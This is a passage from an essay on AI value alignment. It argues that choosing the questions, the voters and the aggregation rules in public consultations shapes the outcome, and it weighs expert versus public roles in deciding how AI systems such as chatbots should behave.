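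In the kidney experiments, for example, participants could consider how much a patient used to drink because the researchers had listed it. Someone who thought that the patient's religion or criminal record mattered had no way to say so. Leaving such factors out may be wise, but it overrules some people completely, which no weighting rule in the last two sections would do. Mushkani (2026) makes a similar point about AI for urban design, where researchers turn a street into a list of visual features and a community's judgment into a label. Mushkani writes that these translations determine "which forms of knowledge count".

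Choosing who votes can have an even larger effect. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used software to score the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline about a family. The county said that community engagement was a priority and that it had held six meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of the official documents, found that the "community" in them consisted of service providers, and that families appeared only as people described by the data. This had the effect of a weighted vote in which the providers' views had some weight and the families' views had none.

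Grouping people also changes how much each of them counts. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) tests voting methods on data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. It treats each country as one voter and includes 137 countries, after excluding those that had fewer than 1,000 complete answers or whose answers didn't fit its model well. If one country provided 2,000 answers and another 2 million, each answer from the first would have roughly 1,000 times as much influence. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but a carmaker that programmed its cars this way would be deciding that countries, rather than people, should count equally.

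Developers then have to combine the answers. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing how to do this is also a moral decision, and that collecting people's opinions moves the moral questions elsewhere instead of avoiding them. Their example is a social media company deciding whether to remove a news post with the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child during a war. Removing the post does well at protecting children but badly at preserving history. Leaving it up does the reverse, and also does well at keeping public-domain material available.

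If the company counts the points in favor, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If it allows only options with at least two points in favor, only leaving the post up is permissible. But if a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. Even if everyone agreed on every point, the answer would still depend on which rule the company had chosen.

AI developers make these choices, and Selling and Strimling (2026) find in *Shaping AI from within* that developers' values and ideologies differ significantly from other people's. That doesn't show that developers choose badly, but it means a choice that seems obvious to all of them may be controversial among the public.

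*Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether to weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise, historical exclusion or equal representation, and concludes that no answer is neutral. Some answers are still better than others. Consulting the families in Allegheny County, for example, would clearly have been better than leaving them out. But the lack of a neutral option undermines one common argument against giving experts more say, which is that equal votes keep the developer from influencing the outcome. The developer has already influenced it by deciding what the votes are about, who casts them and how to count them.

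### Whom the companies ask

Companies often say they want to involve the public, but they have done less than these statements suggest. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) notes that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. Daly argues that the people who depend on schools and public agencies should have a say in how those institutions use AI.

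In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey that asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behavior it wants. OpenAI reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they didn't. But the company wrote the document, chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on, so in Dowding's terms the participants were an advisory commission.

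OpenAI gave experts a more direct role in deciding how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. It said in October 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and that the share of responses falling short of the behavior it wanted had dropped by 65% to 80%. That effect is much larger than the survey's, though the two measure different things. Giving experts more say is also easier to justify here, because most people, whatever their moral views, want a suicidal person to survive, and clinicians can check which ways of responding tend to help.

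Anthropic asked outside experts for comments on the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Commenting gives experts still less control, because a company can ignore a comment without anyone noticing. To show that consultation mattered, a company could publish each recommendation with its reply, as governments sometimes do with the reports of their commissions. Outsiders could then see whether the company followed ethicists more often than the public, or followed either only when it already agreed.

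### Expert reasons and equal votes

Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor the public should decide alone, and they describe several ways to involve both. Working out what an AI system should do involves identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong they are, and combining them into a verdict. Experts and the public could divide these steps between them or share a step. For example, the public could propose reasons, and experts could then add missing ones or veto those they thought irrelevant.

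Letting a panel of ethicists veto reasons would need the kind of justification that Estlund demands. The panel might remove "the Bible forbids it" from the abortion scenario, and the woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card could do nothing about it. Letting ethicists add reasons needs much less justification, because participants can ignore an added reason, such as a note about falling behind in mathematics, and nobody has to accept that the ethicist is wiser.

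Having better judges write notes seems the most defensible way to use them, if such judges exist. If their advantage is that they notice things other people miss, as the women in Peter's house did, a note passes on much of that advantage to everyone who can understand it. Notes also work if the developer has picked the wrong experts, because participants can reject bad reasons, which they can't do with a weight of 3.4.

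Critics on both sides could still object. Brennan might say that a participant who ignores good reasons threatens users as much as one who never saw them. A short test of whether participants understood the notes would partly answer this objection, but it would not catch people who understand a reason and give it too little weight. If experts are better mainly at weighing reasons, not at finding them, giving everyone an equal vote will waste most of what experts know.

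A supporter of democracy might object to the influence experts gain by choosing what goes in the notes. The developer can measure this influence by showing the notes to a random half of the participants. If 80% approve the move to curiosity without the notes and 45% approve it with them, the note writers have removed an arrow without voting. It would be fairer to let a supporter of each value write one of the notes, and to ask parents as well as ethicists. Users should also be able to read the notes, since the result affects them and most of them had no vote.

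Steingrüber and Baum also suggest letting experts decide some questions and the public decide others. This makes sense where experts have a record that anyone can check, as clinicians do with suicidal patients. But somebody has to sort the questions, and the abortion scenario raises both kinds. A doctor should decide what the chatbot tells the girl about medical risks and how long she has to choose, but should have only one vote on whether it encourages her to consult her pastor.
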